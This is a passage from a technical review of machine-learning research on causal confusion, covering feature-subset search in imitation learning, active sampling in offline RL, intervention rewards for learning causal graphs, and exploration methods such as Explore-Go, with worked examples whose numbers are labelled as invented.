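where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture of all of them. It asks the expert what to do in the states with the highest disagreement, and scores each subset by how well its policy predicts the answers. The regression and the distribution then work as before, with minus the prediction error in place of the return. The published pseudocode omits the minus sign and, taken literally, would favour the subsets that predict the expert worst.

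### An illustration with two features

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a driving program has two features, "pedestrian ahead" and "brake light on", and has run each of the four possible policies once.

| Features the policy uses | Invented return | Return predicted by the regression | Probability before | Probability after ($\tau = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
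| Pedestrian only | 10 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.814 |
| Brake light only | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Both | 3 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.110 |

The average is 6.5 for policies that use the pedestrian and 1.5 for the others, so the pedestrian gets a weight of $+5$. The average is 2 for policies that use the brake light and 6 for the others, so the light gets a weight of $-4$. The program now includes the pedestrian with probability $\sigma(2.5) = 0.924$ and the light with probability $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. Multiplying these out gives the last column. The program returns the policy that uses only the pedestrian.

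The regression assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other features are, but this can be false. If either feature is enough but using both makes the policy perform worse, the returns might be 0 with neither feature, 10 and 9 with one feature alone, and 5 with both. Both weights would then be positive, and the program would choose both features even though either one alone would do better. De Haan and colleagues defend treating the features as independent by saying that they keep only the most probable subset in the end, but that doesn't help when the regression ranks the wrong subset first.

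### How many tests it took

With policy execution, the imitator performed almost as well on MountainCar and Hopper as one that had never seen the previous action. This took tens of episodes, with at most about 25 run on MountainCar and 100 on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues found that the chosen subsets contained the true causes and left out the previous action.

The Atari games needed an extra step, because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. De Haan and colleagues trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, with a penalty that encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the scene. The first version of their paper, from May 2019, reports rewards for the games after 1,000 episodes of intervention.

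| Imitator | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, no digit | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Compressed image, no digit | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Compressed image with digit | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Compressed image with digit, after intervention | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Compressed image with digit, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

By these figures from de Haan and colleagues, the interventions recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the digit in Pong but only about half in Enduro. In UpNDown, they raised performance above that of the imitator that never saw the digit, so the selection probably removed other unhelpful features too. Compression itself lowered performance, most of all in UpNDown.

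The dropout row is an ablation that uses the same network, trained with random subsets of features, but leaves every feature switched on when the policy runs. This helped somewhat on MountainCar and Hopper, but in the games it improved only UpNDown, so training with random subsets is not enough without the search. In another ablation, de Haan and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution over subsets with one inferred from the recordings. The inferred distribution sped up the early episodes on MountainCar, did not help on Hopper, and was too hard to train on the games.

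They also checked which features the program had selected in Pong. They took a frame, gave random values to the features the program had rejected, and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they instead gave random values to the same number of features chosen at random, the ball and paddles changed too.

Expert queries worked less well. They closed part of the gap on MountainCar with fewer than 20 queries and on Hopper with about 140, but were ineffective in the games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This seems plausible, since a policy can agree with the expert in most states and still lose a point through a single mistake.

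The natural comparison for this mode is DAgger, an established method that runs the imitator, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and retrains on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Its task is harder because it uses the answers to teach the policy, while de Haan and colleagues use them only to choose among policies they already have. They also compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the imitator practises in the environment until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from the recordings. On Hopper, GAIL did about as well with the previous action visible as without it, but it needed some 1,500 episodes to match the result that policy execution reached in tens. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

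### Choosing which records to learn from

Often nobody can run a half-trained policy or question the expert. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) study an agent that has only a fixed set of recordings. The recordings include rewards, so the agent, unlike an imitator, can learn from them. It uses conservative Q-learning, an offline version of Q-learning that penalizes high value estimates for actions not in the data.

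Such a program can't create a revealing situation, but the recordings may already contain a few. Training normally draws records uniformly at random, so these few have little influence. Gupta and colleagues draw records with probability proportional to a score,

$$p_i = \frac{\text{score}_i}{\sum_j \text{score}_j},$$

and compare three scores. Two of them use an ensemble, a group of networks that each estimate the value of every action. The score is the variance of the advantage across the ensemble, $\text{Var}(A(s,a))$, where $a$ is either the recorded action or the action that the program currently prefers. They use advantages because two networks can rank actions identically while their raw values differ by a constant, and the subtraction removes the constant. The remaining score is the temporal-difference error, the mismatch between the estimated value of an action and the reward plus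 the discounted value of the next state. All three rules can find unusual records without anyone naming the misleading cue. Because an untrained ensemble's disagreements mean little, Gupta and colleagues begin with one pass of uniform sampling.

Their first test, Traffic-World, is a small grid in which a car queues at a traffic light. A tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped. Obeying the tile instead of the light gives the right action for 98% of the data points in 7,000 episodes. The exceptions include being first in the queue at a red light. The evaluation used four fixed scenarios, three of them rare in the data, because an average over all the data could hide failures in rare situations.

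With uniform sampling, the program eventually learned to handle these scenarios, but it took four times as many training steps as an identical program whose recordings had no tile. With active sampling, it learned about as quickly as it would have without the tile, although results with the temporal-difference score varied considerably between runs. Gupta and colleagues also checked the ranking of one kind of revealing record, in which the tile was yellow but the car rightly moved forward. After a single pass of uniform training, these records were in the 98th percentile of the variance scores, which is direct evidence that the ensemble's predictions differed on the right records.

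A larger test used the maze game with the mouse and the cheese, in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. Gupta and colleagues recorded 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal at a random position (the paper's appendix reverses the two counts, apparently by mistake). In mazes with randomly placed goals, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half as many steps, and the variance version also took less computing time, but the final rewards were similar.

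It might not have had the chance to do so in practice. The score in mazes with the goal in the corner stopped improving after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, when the program trained with uniform sampling had not yet learned the correct goal. A developer whose test set resembled the recordings would have seen no further progress and stopped training there.

In Enduro, a racing game, uniform sampling did not catch up with active sampling. Gupta and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, and active sampling's best score was about 40% higher. Active sampling with 70% of the recordings also beat uniform sampling with all of them. However, Gupta and colleagues had tried 20 Atari games, only a few of which showed this kind of confusion, and picked Enduro because the effect there was consistent.

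The quality of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates affected how fast it learned. Gupta and colleagues trained ensembles of 3 and 10 networks on identical records and let only one ensemble choose those records. Both learned faster when the larger ensemble chose, though the gap shrank after a longer initial period of uniform sampling. Keeping the records' scores up to date also mattered. A version that saved computation by rescoring only the records it had just used needed twice as many training steps in Enduro to reach a slightly lower final reward.

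Active sampling might work poorly in noisy environments, which these benchmarks barely test. A record can have a large error because it breaks a false correlation, or because the outcome was partly random and no program could have predicted it. Sampling by the temporal-difference score might keep selecting the second kind, a problem Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. In the tasks with short episodes, repeatedly training on the same few records also sometimes made the value estimates explode. Scoring whole episodes instead of single steps made training more stable.

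### What the tests depend on

The method of de Haan and colleagues needs features that separate the cause from the distraction. If one feature mixes the two, no subset of features can keep one and drop the other. They tested this on MountainCar by rotating the three inputs so that each mixed all three. With policy execution, the return after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137. With expert queries, the return after 20 queries was −165 instead of −140. The drop with policy execution was fairly small, but the task had only three features.

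*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separated features are unnecessary. Chen and colleagues applied the same search to a simulated robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes always lay on the table. Without them, a standard imitator's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.23, while the version with the search reached 0.82 after 50 search episodes. A randomly chosen subset reached 0.48, so both the search and training with masked features contributed a good deal. Training with one to six distracting cubes, each number equally common, did better still, at 0.91.

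Their proof shows that the expert's rule is well defined even if the features influence one another, but not that the search will find the features the rule uses. The image encoder in this experiment produced 153,600 numbers, and 50 episodes cannot determine a separate weight for each. The search more likely found a mask that happened to work well than the true causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trying every subset is impossible and that they need a more efficient way to sample subsets.

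Both approaches also assume that the right explanation is among the candidates. If the expert reacts to something that the recordings don't show, every subset is wrong, and the search returns the least bad one. Gupta and colleagues don't list candidates explicitly but rely on the networks in the ensemble to differ. If all the networks settle on the same false cue, they agree on the records that would reveal the error, so those records score low. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) raised a similar worry about expert queries, since the wrong policies might agree with one another. Missing some revealing states does little harm, because a few good queries can be enough, but if all of them were missed, the expert's answers could not show which policy is right.

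Getting access to the environment or the expert can be harder than designing the search. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that running an imitator's policy in the real world could be unsafe, and that experts may struggle to say what they would do in a state presented out of context. Some later methods avoid both requirements. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies only the state in which an episode starts, and uses the results to mask misleading features without expert queries or rewards. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its algorithm never masks a true cause, but it tests the algorithm on only two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the imitator's attention with recordings of where a human looked while acting. These recordings add information that the actions don't contain, though a driver's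 glance at the dashboard could still mislead the imitator.

Active sampling needs recordings in which the correlation sometimes fails. Without the 200 randomly placed goals, every record in the maze data would have supported the wrong explanation, and no reweighting could have changed that. Running the policies can reveal more, but only if their own behaviour breaks the correlation. An imitator that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it drives, because the light depends on its own braking. In the original CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the end, the search could not have distinguished a policy that sought the coin from one that just ran right. The distracting cubes in the robot experiment were also a constant part of the training environment. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether these cubes were on the table during the 50 search episodes. If they were, the returns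 could show which policies handled the target cube well, but not which ones would fail without the distracting cubes.

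## Rewarding an agent for disproving its own causal model

The policies that de Haan and colleagues compared could expose a false explanation only if they happened to break the correlation behind it. Training can also reward an agent for breaking correlations. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon tested this at Google Brain in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020). Their program learns a causal model from an agent's experience, then rewards the agent for behaviour that might prove the model wrong. The model describes how the environment works, whereas de Haan and colleagues were looking for the causes of an expert's actions.

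### Why keys seem to restore health

The experiments take place in a small grid world. The agent's health falls at every step and the episode ends when it reaches zero, so the agent has to eat. It can also collect keys to open chests, which give the reward. Opening a chest uses up a key. A button switches a lamp on and off, with no effect on the reward.

Only food restores health. On two of the three maps, however, the agent usually picks up a key before it eats, so its health mostly rises while it is holding one. (One sentence in the paper puts the food before the keys, but the rest of the explanation requires the opposite order.)

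A model with perfect information about the food could still get this right. Volodin and colleagues therefore made the food signal noisy, so that food sometimes appears in cells that contain none. A model that relies on this signal alone will sometimes predict a gain in health that never comes. The wrong model, which uses the combined feature "food and at least one key", fits the data better than the correct one, presumably because it ignores the false food that the agent meets before it has a key. It also loses very little accuracy by requiring a key, since the agent rarely eats without one.

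### From a model to an experiment

The experimenters wrote functions that turn each step of the game into a list of features, such as the agent's health and its number of keys. The model predicts every feature from the features one step earlier:

$$f_t = W f_{t-1} + b.$$

The fitting procedure minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in $W$, which pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The remaining weights are the edges of the causal graph. For example, a positive weight from keys to health represents the claim that keys raise health. This is a simple form of Granger causality, in which one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Such a test can easily misclassify a good correlate as a cause.

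The program then works in a loop:

1. A random policy collects the first episodes.
2. The program fits a graph to the stored episodes.
3. It uses the graph to define an intervention reward.
4. PPO trains an agent to maximize that reward.
5. The program adds the agent's episodes to the store, refits the graph and returns to step 3.

The reward stays fixed while the agent trains, even if newer data would give a better model. Keeping old episodes also matters, because the graph has to fit both ordinary play and the interventions.

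Volodin and colleagues treat each new policy as an intervention, since it drives some features to particular values. This is looser than the do-operator, because an agent can change its number of keys only by walking to a key or a chest, which also changes its position and health.

### A graph that should survive every policy

When no model is perfect, the best-fitting graph depends on how the agent acted while collecting the data. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which an agent takes one of two branches, each leading to a different observation. It takes the first with probability $p$. A linear model that cannot distinguish the branches predicts the two observations with weights $p$ and $1-p$. If the agent takes the first branch 90% of the time, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which reflect the agent's habit. The expected squared error is 0.18, but with the same weights it rises to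 1.62 if the agent switches to always taking the second branch. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an error of 0.5 whatever the agent does.

Volodin and colleagues accordingly define the graph they want by its worst case:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi \max_t L_{\pi,t}(G).$$

Here $L_{\pi,t}(G)$ is the error of graph $G$ on $t$ episodes collected by policy $\pi$. For each candidate graph, the two maxima select the policy and number of episodes that give the highest error. The minimum then selects the graph whose highest error is lowest. The paper compares this to how physicists look for laws that no experiment can disprove.

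No program can try every policy, so Volodin and colleagues use a finite sequence of policies and fit the graph to the pooled episodes. This minimizes the average error over the policies tried, which only approximates their worst-case definition. They concede that the definition can become meaningless if different policies lead to drastically different graphs. They suggest averaging over policies instead, with more weight on simple ones, but keep the worst case because it is easier to define and evaluate.

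### How each reward tests the key

The edge reward targets one suspicious link. For a positive edge from feature $f_i$ to feature $f_j$, it is

$$R_{\text{edge}} = f_i - f_j,$$

and for a negative edge it is $f_i + f_j$. To test whether keys raise health, the agent therefore receives reward for having many keys and low health. It learns to hoard keys and avoid food, perhaps eating just enough to prolong the episode. The program estimates its uncertainty about each edge by fitting the model to five different subsets of the data, and tests edges more often when the results disagree.

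The node reward sets a single feature to a target value $x$, which the program draws at random:

$$R_{\text{node}} = -|f_i - x| + \gamma R_{\text{old}}.$$

The second term is a scaled-down version of the environment's reward and keeps the rest of the agent's behaviour roughly normal. (Here $\gamma$ is a coefficient, not the discount factor.) If the feature is the number of keys and the target is zero, the agent can do well by using its key to open a chest and then carrying on without one. It still has to eat to survive, so it produces the missing evidence. If the target is a large number of keys, the agent hoards them. Volodin and colleagues also tried replacing the second term with a penalty for changing the averages and variances of the features, but this failed because the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics.

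The loss reward has no target. It is the model's squared prediction error, where $\tilde f_i^t$ is the predicted value of feature $i$ at step $t$:

$$R_{\text{loss}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^t - \tilde f_i^t\right)^2.$$

An agent that eats without a key gets a high reward because its health rises even though the causal model predicts it will fall. The idea comes from curiosity methods, which reward an agent for reaching states it cannot yet predict.

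The table compares the rewards using invented numbers. Health starts at 0.5, then rises to 1.0 if the agent eats and falls to 0.4 if it does not. The agent has one key or none, and the node reward's target is zero keys. The calculation omits $\gamma R_{\text{old}}$ and errors in other features. One false model predicts that a key alone raises health, and the other predicts that health rises only when the agent has both food and a key.

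| What the agent does | Edge reward, keys to health | Node reward | Loss reward, "key" model | Loss reward, "food and key" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats with a key | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats without a key | −1.0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Has a key but does not eat | 0.6 | −1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Has no key and does not eat | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge reward encourages the agent to have a key and go hungry. This refutes the first false model, but the second predicts it correctly. Testing the edge from the combined feature would instead draw the agent towards false food while it has a key, since the combined feature is then 1 and health is still low, and that would count against the second model. Neither reward directly encourages eating without a key, the behaviour that Volodin and colleagues credit for the success of their interventions.

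### When random exploration is enough

If the true graph predicts the data perfectly under every policy, and every other graph makes an error under some policy, random exploration will eventually find the true graph. Volodin and colleagues prove this by noting that a random policy has some chance of making the same moves as any other policy, including one that exposes a false graph's error. Given enough data, the random policy's episodes will include the episodes that expose the error. A graph's average error is zero only if its error is zero on every episode, so a single counterexample rules out a graph.

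Noise changes this, because even the true graph then makes errors. A false graph's slight advantage on common episodes can outweigh its large errors on rare ones. Volodin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of states. One initial choice leads directly to state C, where the agent collects a reward of 1. The other leads into the chain, where the agent must choose correctly between two actions $n$ times in a row to reach state B and also collect 1.

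The model predicts the reward from two features. The first is the robust one, which signals the reward in both states but reads 0 instead of 1 with probability $p$. The second is always 1 in state C and always 0 in state B, so it is a perfect predictor for an agent that never reaches B. If a fraction $q$ of the rewards comes from B, the best-fitting weight on the robust feature is

$$w_1 = \frac{q}{p+q-pq}.$$

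With $p = 0.01$ and $q$ taken as $2^{-n}$ for random play, the weights come out as follows.

| Correct choices in a row | Chance of reaching state B | Weight on the robust feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

With 20 choices, random play reaches B about once in a million attempts. Collecting more random data would not help, because rewards from B would still make up the same tiny fraction of it. Without noise, $p$ would be 0 and the formula would give a weight of 1 for any $q$ above zero, which agrees with the proof. With the noise, a policy that reaches B half the time raises the weight on the robust feature to 0.99. Relying on the robust feature alone gives an error of at most 0.01 under any policy, whereas relying on the spurious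 one gives an error of 1 for an agent that always goes to B. The robust feature is therefore better under the minimax definition.

By the same formula, the weight exceeds 0.9 once about 8% of the rewards come from B, so the intervention data don't have to make up half the total.

An intervention reward does not remove the difficulty of reaching B for the first time. If the model correctly predicts what happens along the chain, the loss reward is zero until the agent reaches the end, so PPO starts with the same odds as random play. In 50,000 episodes, the most Volodin and colleagues ran, a random policy would have about a 5% chance of completing a 20-step chain at least once. The node reward might help in the grid world because opening a chest removes the key, which earns a reward even before the agent has eaten. The method is best suited to situations that ordinary play rarely produces but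 a partly trained agent can reach.

### Results on three maps

Volodin and colleagues compared the rewards in three environments. Environment A is a 5-by-5 grid with items in random places. The food and key have no fixed relationship, and both a random policy and a policy trained on the game's own reward produced data that revealed the true graph. Environment A serves as a control by showing that the model can learn the right graph from suitable data.

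Environment B has a fixed map where the agent must collect the key before the food. Environment C is a 10-by-10 grid with random positions, but the food is always close to the key and the chest is far away. In both environments, random play and ordinary training "extremely rarely" led to the true graph.

In B, Volodin and colleagues ran each reward 10 times with 0, 5 and 20 interventions, where 0 means training on the game's own reward. With more interventions, the median number of episodes needed to find the true graph fell for the loss and edge rewards. The loss reward worked best overall. The edge and node rewards led to the right graph quickly once the program picked the right target, but it often picked others. A model with 10 features has up to 100 possible edges, few of which matter for this mistake.

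The program found the true graph faster when it tried all the other edges before testing the same one again. Choosing uncertain edges also worked better than choosing edges at random, although uncertainty made little difference when choosing nodes.

In C, the program found the true graph only with interventions, and more interventions gave better results. Volodin and colleagues had expected the edge and node rewards to do better in harder environments, where an agent seemed unlikely to find the right experiment by chance without a specific target. Instead, those rewards stopped producing useful policies when features or complexity were added, so the researchers did not test them extensively in C. The ranking of the three rewards therefore rests mainly on B, with only 10 runs per setting.

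### A better graph is not yet a better agent

Volodin and colleagues measured success by the cosine similarity between the learned graph and the true one, which is 1 when the two matrices of edges have the same pattern. Computing it requires the true graph, so it works only in an environment that the experimenter understands completely. The score can also stay high when a large graph contains an important mistake. If the true graph has 20 equally weighted edges, and the learned graph has 19 of them but replaces the edge from food to health with one from keys to health, the similarity is still 0.95. In B, the comparison covered only the causes of health, which makes such a mistake much easier to detect.

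Volodin and colleagues did not test whether the corrected graph makes an agent behave better. The agents in the loop learned to maximize intervention rewards, and none used the finished graph to play the game. The researchers suggest that a later system could choose subgoals by following chains of causes in the graph, which might make it more robust. Until someone tests this, the experiment shows only that directed exploration can correct a model, which may not be enough to correct a policy. In the Frozen T-Maze, for example, the policy network stopped using the signal even though it had learned the signal's meaning earlier in training.

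The hand-made features also made the task easier. A linear model cannot represent "food and at least one key" without a separate feature for the combination, so the experimenters added such features themselves. The program therefore started with both the right explanation and the plausible but wrong one among its candidates. An agent that receives only pixels would first have to find features that could express either explanation.

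Volodin (2021) takes up that problem in a master's thesis, *CauseOccam*. The method trains a network to extract features from raw observations while searching for a model of those features with as few edges as possible. In a version of the grid world without objects, it recovered the agent's two coordinates. It also recovered health when the observations contained only the health bar and the agent's position. Volodin leaves combining the method with interventions to future work.

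Learned features also make success harder to measure. In another of Volodin's tests, the environment had five counters, and each action increased one of them. The program found a correct graph with fewer edges than he had expected, because it used the number of steps so far as a feature and could work out one counter by subtracting the others from that total. More than one graph can be right, so similarity to a single reference graph would not be a fair score. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) instead reduces the dependence on hand-made features by extracting descriptions of the objects in a scene before learning a causal model.

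### The attraction of noise

Like the temporal-difference score that Gupta and colleagues tested, the loss reward can be high simply because an outcome is random. For a single feature with random outcomes, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\tilde f)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f]-\tilde f\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The first term disappears once the model predicts the average correctly, but the variance remains. In the invented example, eating without a key earns a reward of 0.36 until the program corrects the model, and nothing after that. A feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 0.25, so an agent observing it would keep earning 0.25 at every step. An agent with access to such a feature could watch it indefinitely instead of testing the model.

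The loss reward worked in both B and C despite the false food. However, that noise seems to have been spread across the grid, so the agent could not find more of it by going to a particular place. Volodin and colleagues did not test an environment with a concentrated source of randomness.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) compares causal graphs learned from random actions with those learned from a curiosity-driven policy, using a simulated robot that handles objects, one of which moves at random. Random actions led to more false edges, while the curiosity-driven policy led to more missing edges, especially those linking the robot's gripper to the randomly moving object and to an object that cannot move. The paper attributes the missing edges to procrastination, a common failure in which a curious agent lingers over unpredictable events instead of exploring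 further. The comparison used only three runs per method, but it suggests that a curiosity reward can reduce false edges while causing more real ones to be missed.

Subtracting the error of a second model may reduce this problem. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) trains a causal model, which uses only selected links, alongside a dense model, which can use them all. In simplified notation, its curiosity reward is

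$$r_{\text{cur}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(P_{\text{env}}\,\|\,P_{\text{causal}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{env}}\,\|\,P_{\text{dense}})\bigr],$$

where $P_{\text{env}}$ describes what actually happens next. Errors that both models make cancel out, so the agent gains little from events that neither can predict. The training objective adds this reward to the ordinary task reward, with a coefficient that controls its influence.

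This reward is better at finding missing links than at disproving false ones. In the grid world, a dense model could use keys to improve its predictions during ordinary play, while a correct causal model would ignore them. The reward might then be positive for the same routine behaviour that made keys look important.

Exploration rewards other than prediction error can also mislead. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well its experience can substitute for the experience that other policies would have produced. The minimax graph has a similar aim, since it also has to hold under policies other than the one that collected the data. They construct a simple environment in which a policy can maximize prediction error and still be Pareto-suboptimal, meaning that some other policy is at least as informative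 in every respect and more informative in at least one. The same is true there of particular rewards for visiting rare states, for gaining information and for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence later events.

Viteri and colleagues also establish conditions under which existing rewards do lead to the best exploration, and construct an objective that increases whenever exploration strictly improves by their criterion. Their counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for the loss reward but does not contradict the success in B and C.

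### Efficiency guarantees and causal confusion

In environments B and C, even random play produced misleading data, so the problem is not limited to agents that have settled into a routine. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that causal confusion can arise in online reinforcement learning when exploration is insufficient, even for algorithms with PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) guarantees.

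Such a guarantee limits how often an algorithm performs badly while it learns. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps $t$ at which

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's current policy, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the best possible expected return from its current state.

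The guarantee covers only states that the agent visits. A policy that navigates the Frozen T-Maze by location alone makes no mistakes on its usual routes, so it would add nothing to the count.

Lyle and colleagues formalize the problem of identifying the causal structure of a Markov decision process and emphasize the role of the policy that collects the data. This partly explains why they reach a different conclusion from Schulte and Poupart, whose theorem concerns only the effects of actions.

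*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* proposes an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment. According to its abstract, the strategy avoids causal confusion better than existing state-of-the-art methods and improves robustness and generalization in a range of tasks. These claims concern agents' performance, which Volodin and colleagues did not measure, but the abstract gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A slightly different abstract, in an anonymous listing of the paper, adds that causal confusion can cause "catastrophic failure" after even mild changes in the environment.

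Lyle later took a different approach to spurious features. The doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) has no chapter on robust exploration. Its last research chapter presents a way of learning representations that ignore spurious differences between environments. In one test, a simulated cheetah trains with some camera angles and then has to run with another. With this kind of method, the experimenter has to supply the variation that an exploring agent would have to find for itself. Yarin Gal, who co-authored the exploration paper, also worked on the active sampling method of Gupta and colleagues, which searches existing records for revealing cases.

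Later work on causal exploration often has a different aim. *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (2024) updates a causal graph as the agent explores and uses it to choose what data to collect, mainly so that the agent can learn a model from fewer samples. Lange (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, still describes combining causal models with curiosity and hypothesis-driven exploration as a promising area of ongoing research.

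An agent can also use a causal graph to guide exploration without trying to disprove it. *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a graph of important steps, then uses it to give the agent extra rewards or subgoals. This can make learning more efficient when the graph is right. But if the graph contains the false edge from keys to health, the system might send the agent to fetch a key before every meal, producing more data in which keys seem to restore health.

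## Broad exploration at the start of each episode

Training the agent from many more states may make its shortcuts fail in some of them, without anyone having to identify the shortcuts. This is simpler than testing a list of candidate explanations, as de Haan and colleagues did, or trying to disprove a causal model, as Volodin and colleagues did. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, with a method called Explore-Go. In each training episode, the agent first explores without regard to reward, then starts the task from wherever it ended up.

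### Contexts the agent can and cannot reach

Explore-Go is meant for agents that train on a finite set of contexts and then face new ones without further training. A context is everything the environment fixes at the start of an episode, which amounts to a level and the agent's starting position. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, the context consists of the positions of the goal and doorways, and the agent's starting cell and direction. Training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

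A state is reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. A context is reachable if its starting state is reachable. In Four Rooms, an agent can walk to a different starting cell but can't move the goal or a doorway, so a test context is reachable only if its goal and doorways match those of a training context.

An agent could handle every reachable context without generalizing, since a lookup table with the best action for each reachable state would be enough. In an unreachable context, every state is new, so extra exploration can help only indirectly, by changing what the network learns from the states it does visit. Weltevrede and colleagues focus on this harder case.

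### How extra states can break a correlation

Their example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. In each of the four training contexts, the background is a different colour and the agent starts at the end of a different arm. The agent can move along the arms or go directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

On the best routes, the agent sees each colour in only one arm, so it can choose the right move from colour alone. If it practises from every cell in every context, it also sees each colour in the other three arms, where the right move is different. Because the arms are symmetrical, colour then predicts the best move no better than a random guess among the four moves.

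Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as cropped or recoloured pictures. Normally somebody has to choose alterations that don't change the right answer. In the cross, exploration provides them, because the same arm appears against four backgrounds and requires the same move each time.

PPO agents mastered the four training contexts but did not reliably find the goal against a white background, which they had never seen. Agents trained with Explore-Go learned more slowly but reached a similar training score and did significantly better against the white background. These results are averages over 100 runs.

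### The procedure

Explore-Go changes only how the agent collects experience:

1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a number of steps $k$ uniformly between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. A pure exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward, controls the agent for $k$ steps.
3. The learning agent takes over and treats the current state as the start of its episode. If it has a memory, the program clears it.
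4. The agent finishes the episode as usual, including any exploration its algorithm normally does, and trains only on this part.

A separate exploration agent can train on the experience from step 2. Because the main agent learns only from what happens after it takes over, the method works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO. The effect is the same as adding starting positions to the environment.

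In the cross, the exploration policy simply acted at random. In Four Rooms, it learned from a bonus for rarely tried actions,

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ during all of training. The agent received the bonus only the first time it tried the action in an episode.

The maximum $K$ was 8 in the cross and 50 in Four Rooms, where episodes last at most 100 steps. Test performance in Four Rooms did not depend strongly on $K$, but it tended to fall at the extremes. A very small $K$ produced few new starting positions, and a very large one left little of each episode for training.

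A compulsory phase also keeps the agent exploring. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mapped where an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus went in a grid of nine rooms. The agent explored widely at first, then quickly settled on the shortest path from start to goal. Another method, which kept expanding the explored area, did substantially better when the experimenters gave it random goals.

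### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already linked exploration to performance in new environments. They began with a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent always trained from one corner and had to reach a neighbouring corner. In the test, it started from the corner diagonally opposite the goal. One agent explored by taking occasional random actions. Another chose the action with the highest value of

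$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both quickly solved the training task, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner.

This was a reachable test, and the agents stored their values in tables, so no misleading cue was involved. The first agent had learned too little about the rest of the grid. The experiment shows that exploration can fill gaps in an agent's knowledge, which is different from removing a shortcut.

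For larger tasks, Jiang and colleagues developed exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE). EDE directs the agent to actions whose value the agent could learn more about, and is designed to ignore randomness in the outcomes. Separating the two is especially important when there are many levels, because the same screen can lead to different returns depending on which level the agent is in.

The network has $M$ output heads, each of which predicts $N$ quantiles of the return, describing how widely it might vary. If $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average across heads, the uncertainty that more data could remove is

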